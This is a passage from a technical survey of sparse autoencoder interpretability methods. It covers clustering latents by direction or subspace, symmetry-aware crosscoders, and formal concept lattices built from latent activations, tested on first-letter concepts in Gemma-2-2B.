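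The plane found by clustering SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers to −2.01, where lower is better, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When applied to layer 6, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the fitted plane scored about 0.03. This is the best evidence that clustering by direction can find something the model uses. GPT2-Small also has the circles but gets only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

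### Capturing a curve or tiling it

The number of latents an SAE uses for a circle affects whether clustering can find the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle and found that using more latents, each active on a shorter arc, slightly lowers the training loss. If the latents are evenly spaced, neighbours are 90, 45 and 15 degrees apart, so their cosines are 0, 0.71 and 0.97. Clustering with a cosine threshold of 0.5 would therefore leave the four latents ungrouped. It could group the eight or the 24 only by chaining neighbours together, because latents on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −1. The cone shape probably helps in real models, since all the latents in the group share a component that raises every cosine.

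Bhalla and colleagues give a more general account of how SAEs represent manifolds, their word for curved, low-dimensional shapes such as rings. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space around the whole shape. The same latents are available for every point, and their activations change smoothly as the point moves. Formally, a group $S^*$ captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision ε if

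$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^*} a_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M},$$

and the group has no more latents than the space around the shape has dimensions. In tiling, each latent instead covers one stretch of the shape. If the stretches barely overlap, Bhalla and colleagues call the result shattering. If many redundant latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the shape, they call it dilution.

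They first trained Top-K SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly when about four latents could fire at once. With fewer, they split the shapes into pieces (shattering), and with more, they spread them over more latents than necessary (dilution). They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of each shape the SAEs could reconstruct as latents were added one at a time. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which suggests dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that indicate the decade, so neither kind identifies the year by itself.

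Compact capture makes it hard to group latents by cosine. Two perpendicular latents can span the plane of a circle, for example, but their cosine is 0. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder achieves compact capture if, among other conditions, all pairs of directions in the dictionary have cosines below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, where $k$ is the number of dimensions around the shape. For a plane, this limit is 1/3, so a clustering threshold of 0.5 would put every latent in a dictionary that meets it into its own cluster.

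Tiling is more favourable to grouping by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues note that even latents for adjacent stretches need not have similar directions. They conclude that there is no particular reason to expect decoder geometry to reveal which latents belong to the same shape. This seems too strong for rings. Cosine similarity failed in their nine-latent test, but the test had only three latents per concept. Three latents spaced evenly around a ring are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.5, even if the full set could be linked through similar neighbours. Using Ising couplings, they did find a group of latents that no one had labelled in advance, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

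Another option is to group latents that share a subspace instead of a direction. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which divides decoder directions into groups that each lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Latents on opposite sides of a ring can then share a cluster without chaining. The method still needs each group to have more latents than its subspace has dimensions. Any two directions span a plane, so a pair that captures a circle looks the same as an unrelated pair.

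*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether real clusters contain more latents than dimensions. It clustered decoder directions from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and counted the dimensions needed to account for 80 percent of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. The 80 percent cut-off explains part of this excess, because even a large set of perpendicular directions would have about 1.25 latents per dimension. The GPT-2 median is well above that level, but the Mistral median is closer to it and so is weaker evidence.

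### Families that differ by a rotation

InceptionV1 has separate detectors for curves at different angles. People readily see these detectors as one family, but their directions can be far apart because each responds to a different orientation. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) built the relation between orientations into both the training and the measure of similarity.

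A crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors at once. Gorton's version takes the activation at one point of an image and predicts the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of that image, made by combining 16 rotations with a flip. Each latent's decoder direction therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating a feature amounts to shifting its blocks around, so the similarity of two latents is the highest cosine over all 32 rearrangements:

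$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos(d_i,\, g(d_j)).$$

Two curve detectors at different angles can score close to 1 on this measure, even if their ordinary cosine is low. The blocks also show the symmetry of a single latent. A line detector matches itself after half a turn, and a curve detector only after a full turn.

In a UMAP plot, the latents fell into clear clusters that largely matched families researchers had already proposed for this layer. A cluster of divots and corners was arranged from angular to curved. A standard SAE for the same layer showed some structure within families, such as among curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were harder to see. Gorton judged this from the plots, without a numerical score, and gaps in a UMAP plot may not reflect real separation in the data. The standard SAE also differed in both its training and its similarity measure, which was ordinary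 cosine similarity, so some of the improvement may come from comparing latents across rotations.

### Grouping descriptions instead of directions

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, an interactive map of 36,864 latents from one layer of the small language model SmolLM2. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each latent from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. An embedding model then turned each description into a vector, and the map places latents with similar description vectors near each other.

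The map has several levels of detail. Its algorithm, HUMAP, takes random walks through a network of similar descriptions and keeps the most visited points as landmarks for the next, coarser level. Each landmark represents the region around it, which a user can open to see the finer level. One landmark for markers and symbols opened into 20 latents, including one group for programming tokens, another for placeholders and code annotations, and a third for list separators. Within a region for punctuation, Marcílio-Jr and Eler also found a rare latent for dashes and list markers.

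This is a practical way to browse a dictionary that is too large to read, but the quality of the groups depends on how accurate the descriptions are. A description based on a latent's strongest examples can miss exceptions, as with the latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short". Two latents with nearly the same description may also fire on different inputs and have different directions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report a case study and don't test whether the groups correspond to anything in SmolLM2's computation.

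### Where direction is a poor guide

Decoder directions work best for recognising near-duplicates. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two small GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that pairs of latents with similar decoder directions tended to have similar activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) covered a much wider range of SAEs and found that latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar written explanations. The rank correlation was only 0.42, however, so there are many exceptions.

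Some exceptions arise because the encoder, not the decoder, controls when a latent fires. Zhang and Wang point out that activation vectors cluster around a common average direction. An encoder row close to that average would make its latent fire on almost every input, so training for sparsity pushes encoder rows to be nearly perpendicular to it. A latent's encoder and decoder can therefore point in noticeably different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between them in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and lower values for Llama-3.1-8B.

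Two latents can thus add similar vectors to a reconstruction but fire in different places. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder rows have a cosine of only 0.21. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same test word by a similar amount.

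Among pairs of latents with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5 percent fire at largely separate positions. Grouping such a pair makes sense for steering a model's output, where the two latents are close substitutes, but not for describing what triggers them, since they are different features.

A latent can have a well-placed decoder direction and still almost never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that this can happen in a Top-K SAE when other latents nearly always have higher scores. A cluster made from weights alone could include such a latent with no sign that it is inactive.

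Grouping by direction also often misses related latents because they point in very different directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) selected the best latent for each of 23 prefixes that begin with "a", such as "ac" and "ak". The median cosine between these latents was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE's median is about what unrelated directions would give, and no reasonable threshold would group most of the latents in either SAE. Some of them may be poor matches for their prefixes, because the selection had no minimum score.

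Related latents can point in opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that some of the most frequently active latents in GPT2-Small have a partner with a cosine similarity close to −1, and suggests that the partner cancels some of the first latent's unwanted activation. Clustering by high cosine similarity would put the two in different groups, although one may exist only to correct the other.

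Parent and child features are harder to group by direction. In their lattice study of Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which a broader latent (the parent) fires on at least 70 percent of the tokens that activate a narrower one (the child). The encoder rows of the two latents were nearly perpendicular, so the angle between encoder rows can't identify the parent. This doesn't rule out similar decoder directions.

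The geometry of ReLU latents makes this less surprising. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and across all of activation space, one latent's active region can contain another's only if their boundaries are parallel. But real inputs fill only a small part of that space. If every real input that activates "canine" also activates "animal", the "canine" region is nested inside the "animal" region among those inputs, whatever the angle between the boundaries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the nesting they found to how the data are distributed, and a list of directions contains no information about that distribution.

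## Building a concept lattice from activations

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that turns a table of objects and properties into a hierarchy. For an SAE, the objects are inputs and the properties are latents. The method uses the same information as co-occurrence counts, but it compares whole sets of latents instead of pairs.

Building a concept lattice starts with a formal context, which consists of a set of inputs $X$, a set of $d$ latents, and a cross wherever an input activates a latent. The eight-word table is a formal context. A latent that barely fires gets the same cross as one that fires strongly.

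### Two maps between inputs and latents

Zhang and colleagues define two maps, one in each direction. For a set $A$ of inputs and a set $M$ of latents,

$$f(A) = \{\,i : \text{latent } i \text{ fires on every input in } A\,\}, \qquad g(M) = \{\,x : \text{every latent in } M \text{ fires on } x\,\}.$$

For example, $f$ sends {tabby, tiger} to {animal, cat}, and $g$ sends {animal, cat} to {tabby, tiger, jaguar}. The set $g(M)$ is the joint region of the latents in $M$. If $M$ is empty, $g(M)$ is the set of all inputs, because $M$ contains no latent that an input could fail to activate. Similarly, $f$ of the empty set is the set of all latents.

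Both maps reverse inclusion. Adding "goldfish" to {tabby, tiger} removes cat from the shared latents, and adding pet to {animal, cat} shrinks the joint region to {tabby}. One rule connects the two maps:

$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A).$$

The left side means that every input in $A$ activates every latent in $M$, and the right side means that every latent in $M$ fires on every input in $A$. The two sides are equivalent because both hold exactly when the part of the table with rows $A$ and columns $M$ has a cross in every cell. Two maps with this property form a Galois connection.

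### Closure and formal concepts

The closure of a set of inputs $A$ is $g(f(A))$, the set of all inputs that activate every latent shared by the members of $A$.

The closure always contains $A$. Setting $M = f(A)$ in the rule makes the right side $f(A) \subseteq f(A)$, which is always true, so $A \subseteq g(f(A))$. The closure is also the smallest joint region that contains $A$. If another joint region $g(M)$ contains $A$, then $M \subseteq f(A)$ by the rule, and because adding latents can only remove inputs, $g(f(A)) \subseteq g(M)$. Closing a set a second time changes nothing, because the smallest joint region that contains a joint region is that region itself.

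"Jaguar" activates three latents: animal, cat and vehicle. No other word activates all three, so the closure of {jaguar} is {jaguar}. "Truck" activates only vehicle, which also fires on "jaguar" and "bus", so the closure of {truck} contains all three words.

A formal concept, or node, is a pair $(E, M)$, where $E$ is a set of inputs called the extent and $M$ is a set of latents called the intent. Each set determines the other, with $E = g(M)$ and $M = f(E)$. In the table, a node with a non-empty extent and intent is a block of crosses that can't gain another row or column without including a blank. The rows for tabby, tiger and jaguar and the columns for animal and cat form such a block.

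### The ten nodes of the eight-word table

Every extent is an intersection of activation regions, so you can find all the extents by adding one latent at a time. The procedure starts with the set of all inputs. For each latent, it intersects the latent's activation region with every extent found so far and keeps any new sets. Animal brings the total to two and canine to three. Cat adds its own region and the empty set, since no word activates both canine and cat, which makes five. Pet adds {poodle}, {tabby} and its own region, which makes eight. Vehicle adds {jaguar} and its own region, for a total of ten.

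| Node | Extent (inputs) | Intent (latents) | Nodes directly above | Inputs with exactly these latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | all eight | none | none | none |
| Animals | poodle, wolf, tabby, tiger, goldfish, jaguar | animal | top | none |
| Vehicles | jaguar, truck, bus | vehicle | top | truck, bus |
| Canines | poodle, wolf | animal, canine | animals | wolf |
| Cats | tabby, tiger, jaguar | animal, cat | animals | tiger |
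| Pets | poodle, tabby, goldfish | animal, pet | animals | goldfish |
| Poodle | poodle | animal, canine, pet | canines, pets | poodle |
| Tabby | tabby | animal, cat, pet | cats, pets | tabby |
| Jaguar | jaguar | animal, cat, vehicle | cats, vehicles | jaguar |
| Bottom | none | all five | poodle, tabby, jaguar | none |

One node is below another when its extent lies inside the other's or, equivalently, when its intent contains the other's. Lower nodes therefore have fewer inputs and more latents. This order makes the ten nodes a concept lattice, in which a node can have several parents, unlike in a tree. For example, the poodle node lies below both canines and pets. O'Neill and colleagues' first spanning tree had to omit the link between those two latents.

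A word has a node to itself only if no other word activates all of its latents. "Poodle", "tabby" and "jaguar" meet this condition, but "wolf" doesn't, because "poodle" activates both of wolf's latents and one more.

The rows for "truck" and "bus" are identical, so every joint region that contains one word also contains the other, and no node separates them. Zhang and colleagues point out that lattice operations can only recombine regions already in the dictionary, so separating the two words would require a new latent that fires on only one of them. There is also no node for {truck, bus}, because isolating those words would require the animal latent to be silent, and a joint region can only require latents to fire.

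### Meet and join

Any two nodes have a meet, the largest node below both, and a join, the smallest node above both:

$$(E_1, M_1) \wedge (E_2, M_2) = \big(E_1 \cap E_2,\; f(E_1 \cap E_2)\big),$$
$$(E_1, M_1) \vee (E_2, M_2) = \big(g(M_1 \cap M_2),\; M_1 \cap M_2\big).$$

The meet of two nodes consists of the inputs they share and every latent that fires on all of those inputs. The shared inputs always form an extent, because they are the joint region of all the latents in either intent. The join consists of the latents the two nodes share and every input that activates all of those latents.

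The meet of cats and pets is the tabby node. The meet of animals and vehicles is the jaguar node, whose intent also includes cat, although neither original intent does. Cat appears because "jaguar", the only word in the table that activates both animal and vehicle, also activates cat. If the table also included "mustang", which names both a horse and a car, the meet would contain both words and its intent would be just animal and vehicle. A lattice describes the inputs in its table, so relations that rest on one or two inputs may disappear in a larger sample.

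The join of canines and cats is the animals node, since animal is the only latent they share. That node also contains "goldfish", so a join can contain more than the union of the two extents. Canines and vehicles share no latents, so their join is the top node. The lattice therefore separates canines–cats from canines–vehicles, although the two pairs had identical scores on every pairwise measure. It also separates cat–pet from cat–vehicle, which share one word each, because the first pair joins at animals and the second at the top.

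These relations depend on exact inclusion, so one missing cross can remove them. Suppose feature absorption stops the animal latent from firing on "wolf". The lattice still has ten nodes, but canines is no longer below animals, and the join of canines and cats moves to the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such failures as a diagnostic, by checking whether each latent labelled as a parent fires on the inputs of its supposed children.

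### From lattice theory to brain cells

Rudolf Wille introduced formal concept analysis in his 1982 paper *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (reprinted as Wille, 2009), building on the lattice theory that Garrett Birkhoff and others had developed in the 1930s. He aimed to interpret lattice theory as concretely as possible to improve communication between lattice theorists and potential users. Most later work takes its definitions from a textbook by Bernhard Ganter and Wille.

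Neuroscientists used the method before SAE researchers did. In 2003, Peter Földiák ordered patterns of active neurons by inclusion and pointed out that a more general category corresponds to a smaller set of active neurons. In *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding*, Endres, Földiák and Priss identified this relation as a Galois connection, so formal concept analysis could be applied to it.

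*Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, NeurIPS 2008) built lattices from recordings of cells in a monkey's temporal lobe, in an area where some cells respond to faces. The monkey saw pictures of people, monkeys, other animals, fruit, scenes and cartoons for 55 milliseconds each, with no gaps. In the resulting tables, a picture received a cross for a cell if the cell's response was more likely to belong to its high range of spike counts than to its low range. One table covered 364 pictures and 13 cells, and another covered 600 pictures and 12 cells.

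In the first lattice, a group of nodes contained only faces. The upper nodes introduced human and cartoon faces and had three cells in their intents. The lower ones mostly introduced single monkey faces, and the lowest had seven cells. Endres and Földiák took this as a sign that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents people. In the companion study with Priss, which used 16 cells and 310 pictures, the faces of the monkey's caregivers were also among the lower nodes, so familiarity or importance may explain the pattern better than species. In the second lattice, some nodes contained faces, others contained mostly roundish things, and a node below both contained pictures with both properties.

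As a check, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses. This leaves the shape of the lattice unchanged but mixes up the extents, and a naive observer could no longer label the nodes. The structures also remained when a cross required a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. These checks are encouraging but preliminary, because the labels came from looking at the pictures and had no numerical score. *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding* (Endres, Földiák and Priss, 2009), a later journal version, also tested whether the results depended on how the responses were converted into attributes. Endres and Földiák left open whether real brains use these structures and proposed recording many cells simultaneously to find out.

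### Lattices in artificial networks

Two studies from 2026 use lattices for purposes other than grouping latents. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train image classifiers that predict readable attributes, such as "has fur", before predicting a class. The lattice is built from a table of classes and their human or AI-generated attribute labels, not from activations. Earlier blocks of the network learn to predict attribute sets that many classes share, and later blocks learn to predict more specific sets. To choose the blocks, the researchers cluster each block's activations, count the classes per cluster, and match the block to a lattice level whose nodes contain a similar number of classes.

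On ImageNet100, a set of images from 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 88.3 percent for a standard model of this type to 91.9 percent. The lattice may not be essential to the gain, since a hierarchy written by GPT-4 reached 91.5 percent. On another dataset, CIFAR100, a simpler version with all the attribute layers at the end of the network reached 82.4 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the full method.

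*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) extracts logical rules from a trained network. It uses a three-dimensional table that records the binary digits of the network's weights for each combination of input attributes and each pattern of active ReLU units. Formal concepts are boxes in this table filled with crosses, which Schmitt converts into logic trees. The example network has five ReLU units and predicts whether a person will donate blood from four facts about them, with 74 percent accuracy. Four of the extracted concepts together cover 305 of the 356 people, and each is at least 70 percent accurate on the people it covers. The method is limited to very small problems because the network needs a separate input for every combination of attributes, which means 16 inputs for four attributes and over a million for 20.

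### How large a lattice can get

A node is determined by its intent, which is a set of latents. Since $d$ latents have $2^d$ subsets, the lattice has at most $2^d$ nodes. A table with $d$ inputs reaches this limit if each input activates every latent except one, and the missing latent is different for each input. Every subset of latents is then an intent, so three latents give eight nodes and 20 give 1,048,576.

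A node is also determined by its extent, so $n$ inputs allow at most $2^n$ nodes, and the smaller of the two limits applies. For the eight-word table, that limit is $2^5 = 32$, but only ten nodes exist.

The actual number depends heavily on how many latents fire on each input. Endres and Földiák generated random tables of ten inputs and ten neurons to show this. With one active neuron per input, the lattice had just ten nodes between the top and the bottom. With five, it had many more, and many of the extra nodes were only overlaps that introduced no new input or neuron. The tables that Vemuri and colleagues used for training show the same effect at a larger scale:

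| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Average attributes per class | Nodes | Upper limit | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 85 | 31 | 64,315 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 37 seconds |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | 16 | 915 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 seconds |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 700 | 18 | 1,593 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5 seconds |

The animal table has far fewer rows and columns than the other two, but its lattice has at least 40 times as many nodes because each class has more attributes and those attributes overlap more.

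A Top-K SAE limits the size of the lattice because at most $k$ latents fire on an input. Each input can therefore contribute at most $2^k$ intents, and $n$ inputs give at most $n \cdot 2^k + 1$ nodes, including the bottom one. This limit is useful when $k$ is 5 but not when it is 40, since $2^{40}$ is about a trillion. One of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-2B has about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, and their data contain 168,964 tokens. Only about 1 percent of the cells in such a table have a cross, but each row has more crosses than the average row in any of the three tables above.

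Adding latents to a table never removes an existing extent, because the old activation regions are still available to intersect. The old nodes keep their order and new ones appear among them. Training a larger SAE from scratch can remove extents, because its latents need not include those of the smaller one.

### Listing and pruning the nodes

Adding one latent at a time, as in the worked example, means comparing each new set with all the extents found so far. Ganter's NextClosure algorithm avoids this by numbering the latents and generating the intents in an order similar to that of words in a dictionary. It computes each intent from the previous one and doesn't need to store the rest. Vemuri and colleagues used another algorithm, Fast Concept Analysis, through a Python package. Any algorithm needs at least one step per node to produce a complete list, so large tables require pruning.

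*On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) connects one common form of pruning to data mining, where retailers look for items that customers often buy together. This pruning keeps only nodes whose extents contain a minimum number of inputs. Every node below a discarded one has even fewer inputs, so the search can stop there. With a minimum of two, the eight-word lattice keeps six nodes but loses poodle, tabby, jaguar and the bottom, which are exactly the nodes that show where two groups overlap.

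Another criterion is stability, which measures how well a node survives when inputs are deleted at random. It is the share of subsets of the extent that still have the same latents in common:

$$\text{stability}(E, M) = \frac{\big|\{A \subseteq E : f(A) = M\}\big|}{2^{|E|}}.$$

The vehicles node has three words and therefore eight subsets. Six contain "truck" or "bus" and still share only the vehicle latent, so its stability is 0.75. Cats scores 0.625. Canines scores 0.5, the same as the single-word nodes, because removing "wolf" leaves only "poodle", which also activates the pet latent. Canines is a sensible category, so a low score may only mean that the sample has too few examples.

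Analysts can also shrink the table before building the lattice by dropping redundant columns or merging similar ones. Kwuida and Ignatov prefer merging, since a column may be meaningful even if it is highly correlated with another. For an SAE, near-duplicate latents would be the natural candidates for merging.

To avoid building most of the lattice, Schmitt computes only the nodes generated by a single row or a single column. There are at most $n + d$ of these, and they still cover every cross in the table. In the eight-word example, this gives eight of the ten nodes, leaving out only the top and the bottom. In a larger lattice, it would also miss nodes that appear only when several latents or inputs are combined.

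In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues look up one node for each labelled concept in Gemma-2-2B instead of listing the whole lattice. An exact lookup would take the closure of the concept's tokens, but few latents fire on every token of a large concept. They therefore take the latents that fire on at least 70 percent of the concept's tokens and choose the one with the smallest activation region. This requires little computation even for a large SAE, but the chosen region may omit up to 30 percent of the concept's tokens, whereas a closure contains all of them.

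## Feature families as intervals of the lattice

A concept lattice places related features near each other but has no built-in borders, so anyone who wants feature families must decide which nodes to group. Zhang and colleagues have proposed two rules. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, a family is the part of the lattice below a parent node, or a smaller interval within that part identified by latents that fire together. In the revised version, from November 2026, a family doesn't need a parent, and nodes form a family if their extents share at least one input.

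Both rules group nodes rather than latents. A node's extent is the joint region of all the latents in its intent, so a dictionary can represent a member of a family without a latent for it. The eight-word table has no latent for pet cats, for example, but the tabby node represents them by combining animal, cat and pet.

### Everything below a parent

Felde and Koyda (2022), in *Interval-Dismantling for Lattices*, give the standard terms for these pieces of a lattice. The ideal of a node is the node plus everything below it, and the filter is the node plus everything above it. If node $c$ lies below node $d$, the interval between them is

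$$[c, d] = \{x : c \le x \le d\},$$

which is the overlap between the filter of $c$ and the ideal of $d$.

The ideal of the animals node has eight members: animals, canines, cats, pets, poodle, tabby, jaguar and the bottom. Only the top and vehicles lie outside it. Four of the eight members are activation regions of single latents, and the other four exist only as combinations. The bottom has no inputs and lies below every parent, so a practical list would leave it out. Families can overlap, since jaguar also lies below vehicles.

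The family below a latent depends only on the inputs that activate that latent, so you can find it without building the whole lattice. Missaoui, Kwuida and colleagues (2009) point out in *Algebraic Operators for Querying Pattern Bases* that keeping only the database rows with a certain property corresponds to taking the ideal below that property's node. In the example, deleting "truck" and "bus", the two words that don't activate animal, and rebuilding the lattice gives the same eight nodes.

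The June version does not specify how co-firing latents select an interval, but a natural reading is that their joint region is the lower node. The cat and pet latents fire together only on "tabby", so the interval runs from the tabby node up to animals. Its four members are tabby, cats, pets and animals. The interval excludes the other four nodes of the ideal because their extents don't contain "tabby".

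Every intent in an interval contains all the upper node's latents, and any others it contains come from the lower node. If the lower node has $p$ latents and the upper node has $q$, the interval has at most $2^{p-q}$ nodes. The interval from tabby to animals reaches its limit of $2^{3-1} = 4$ nodes. The interval from jaguar to animals has the same limit but only three nodes, because no node has exactly animal and vehicle as its intent. In a Top-K SAE with $k = 40$, the interval between one token's node and the node of a single latent could have up to $2^{39}$ nodes, or about 550 billion.

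Missaoui and colleagues also show that certain intervals contain exactly the nodes that become the same node when the table is reduced. For example, if we keep only the words "tabby" and "truck" and the latents animal and vehicle from the eight-word table, one node of the smaller table pairs "tabby" with animal. All four nodes in the interval from tabby to animals become this node, and no other node does. The interval therefore contains the versions of one coarse concept that become distinguishable with more words and more latents.

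### Nodes that share an input

The revised definition has a compact form. Nodes with extents $E_1, \dots, E_r$ and intents $M_1, \dots, M_r$ form a family if

$$E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_r = g(M_1 \cup \dots \cup M_r) \neq \varnothing.$$

Both sides give the extent of the nodes' meet, so a family is a set of nodes whose meet contains at least one input.

The largest family around "tabby" consists of the five nodes whose extents contain it: tabby, cats, pets, animals and the top. This is the filter of the tabby node, which is the interval plus the top. Any interval whose lower node has at least one input therefore also satisfies the revised definition. A whole ideal usually does not, as the canines and cats show.

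| Pair of nodes | Shared parent below the top | Shared input |
|---|---|---|
| cats, pets | animals | tabby |
| canines, cats | animals | none |
| cats, vehicles | none | jaguar |
| canines, vehicles | none | none |

Canines and cats belong together under the June definition but not under the revised one, because no word activates both latents. The only node below both is the bottom, so any interval containing both is the whole ideal of its upper endpoint. Cats and vehicles are the reverse case, because "jaguar" activates both latents but their only common parent is the top, whose ideal is the entire lattice.

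Grouping by parent is better for surveying a subject, such as all the kinds of animal represented in a dictionary, because narrow features under the same broad feature seldom fire together, as O'Neill and colleagues found in their families of scientific topics. A parent and its five children would meet the revised definition only if a single abstract activated all six latents. The revised definition is more useful for explaining what a model represents on one input, because it groups the nodes that apply to that input. It also doesn't require choosing a parent first.

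The two definitions are also sensitive to different errors in the table. If absorption removes animal's cross for "wolf", canines leaves the parent's family, but the two nodes still share "poodle" and so still meet the revised definition. A false cross can instead make unrelated nodes share an input, as canines and vehicles would if vehicle fired on "poodle" by mistake. That error would also add an eleventh node to the lattice, containing "poodle" and "jaguar", which has no sensible meaning.

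One extra node is harmless, but *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (2016) notes that even a little noise can make the number of nodes grow exponentially. Its experiments flipped entries of a table at random and tested whether various scores could pick out the original nodes from the noisy lattice. The scores based on stability became less reliable as the noise increased. Building the full lattice of a real SAE and pruning it afterwards is therefore risky, even when there is enough compute to do it.

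### Letters as test concepts

In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues test the lattice on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first-letter task on which Chanin and colleagues studied absorption. The inputs are the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token follows two lines of random examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the SAEs receive the activation vector from layer 12 at the token itself. The human concepts are the 26 first letters, ignoring case.

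The SAEs come from SAEBench, a public benchmark. Half are ReLU SAEs and half are Top-K. Each type comes in widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six levels of sparsity at each width. The L0 ranges from 18 to 694 for the ReLU SAEs and from 20 to 640 for the Top-K SAEs. Zhang and colleagues chose latents and nodes using 80 percent of each letter's tokens and report results on the remaining 20 percent.

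First letters are convenient test concepts because nobody disputes which tokens belong to them. The model also represents them clearly. A linear classifier trained on the activation vectors correctly identifies the first letter of 95.8 percent of the test tokens, so when an SAE has no good region for a letter, the activation vectors usually still contain the information. However, isolated tokens can reveal only features of words and spelling, not features that depend on a longer text.

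Three scores compare a region with a concept. Precision is the share of the region's tokens that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens that the region contains. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A region that contains every token has perfect recall for the letter b, but its precision and F1 are very low.

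### Why exact intersections lose the concept

Zhang and colleagues call a latent a cover of a letter if it fires on at least 70 percent of the letter's training tokens. Intersecting the regions of all the letter's covers, the standard way to find its node, usually fails. They illustrate this with a small invented table, in which the concept consists of the first five tokens and columns a to d are latents.

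| Token | In the concept | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | × | × | | |
| 2 | yes | × | × | × | |
| 3 | yes | × | × | × | |
| 4 | yes | × | × | × | |
| 5 | yes | × | | × | × |
| 6 | no | × | × | | × |
| 7 | no | × | | | × |
| 8 | no | × | | | |

Under the 70 percent rule, latents a, b and c are covers, since they fire on 100, 80 and 80 percent of the concept. Latent d is not, since it fires on only 20 percent. Latent b misses token 5 and latent c misses token 1, so the intersection of a, b and c contains tokens 2, 3 and 4, which make up 60 percent of the concept. If a cover had to fire on the whole concept, only a would count, and its region is the whole table.

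More covers make this worse. If four covers each independently miss a tenth of a letter, their intersection keeps $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of it. That is below the 70 percent that Zhang and colleagues require to say that a node still holds its concept.

They therefore use the smallest cover, the one that fires on the fewest tokens. In the table this is c, which contains only tokens 2 to 5. Its F1 is 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the whole table and 0.75 for the intersection.

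The same thing happens in real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a concept's node failed to hold the concept, and how often it held that concept and no other labelled one. Besides the letters, they used sentences from Yelp reviews and photographs from Imagenette, a small collection of image classes.

| Data | SAE type | Loses its concept: intersection | Loses its concept: smallest cover | Holds only its concept: intersection | Holds only its concept: smallest cover |
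|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | ReLU | 99% | 4% | 0% | 62% |
| First letters | Top-K | 84% | 3% | 5% | 59% |
| Imagenette | ReLU | 59% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Imagenette | Top-K | 38% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| Yelp | ReLU | 43% | 2% | 1% | 16% |
| Yelp | Top-K | 44% | 4% | 3% | 10% |

The figures for Imagenette and Yelp look better than they are, because between 38 and 56 percent of their concepts have no usable cover. Either no latent fires on enough of the concept, or the smallest latent that does so also fires on more than half of all inputs.

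Holding only one letter in full is also a weak result, because the node can still contain many tokens from several other letters. Zhang and colleagues found 570 combinations of an SAE and a letter in which the smallest cover held that letter and no other in full. At least 70 percent of the cover's tokens started with the letter in only 50 of those combinations.

On artificial data, the smallest cover keeps the concept more often than the intersection but is less selective. For separate clusters of points in a plane, the share of concepts in Top-K SAEs with a node that contains nothing else is 48 percent with the intersection and 34 percent with the smallest cover. Isolating a cluster takes several flat boundaries, so a single latent tends to include neighbouring clusters.

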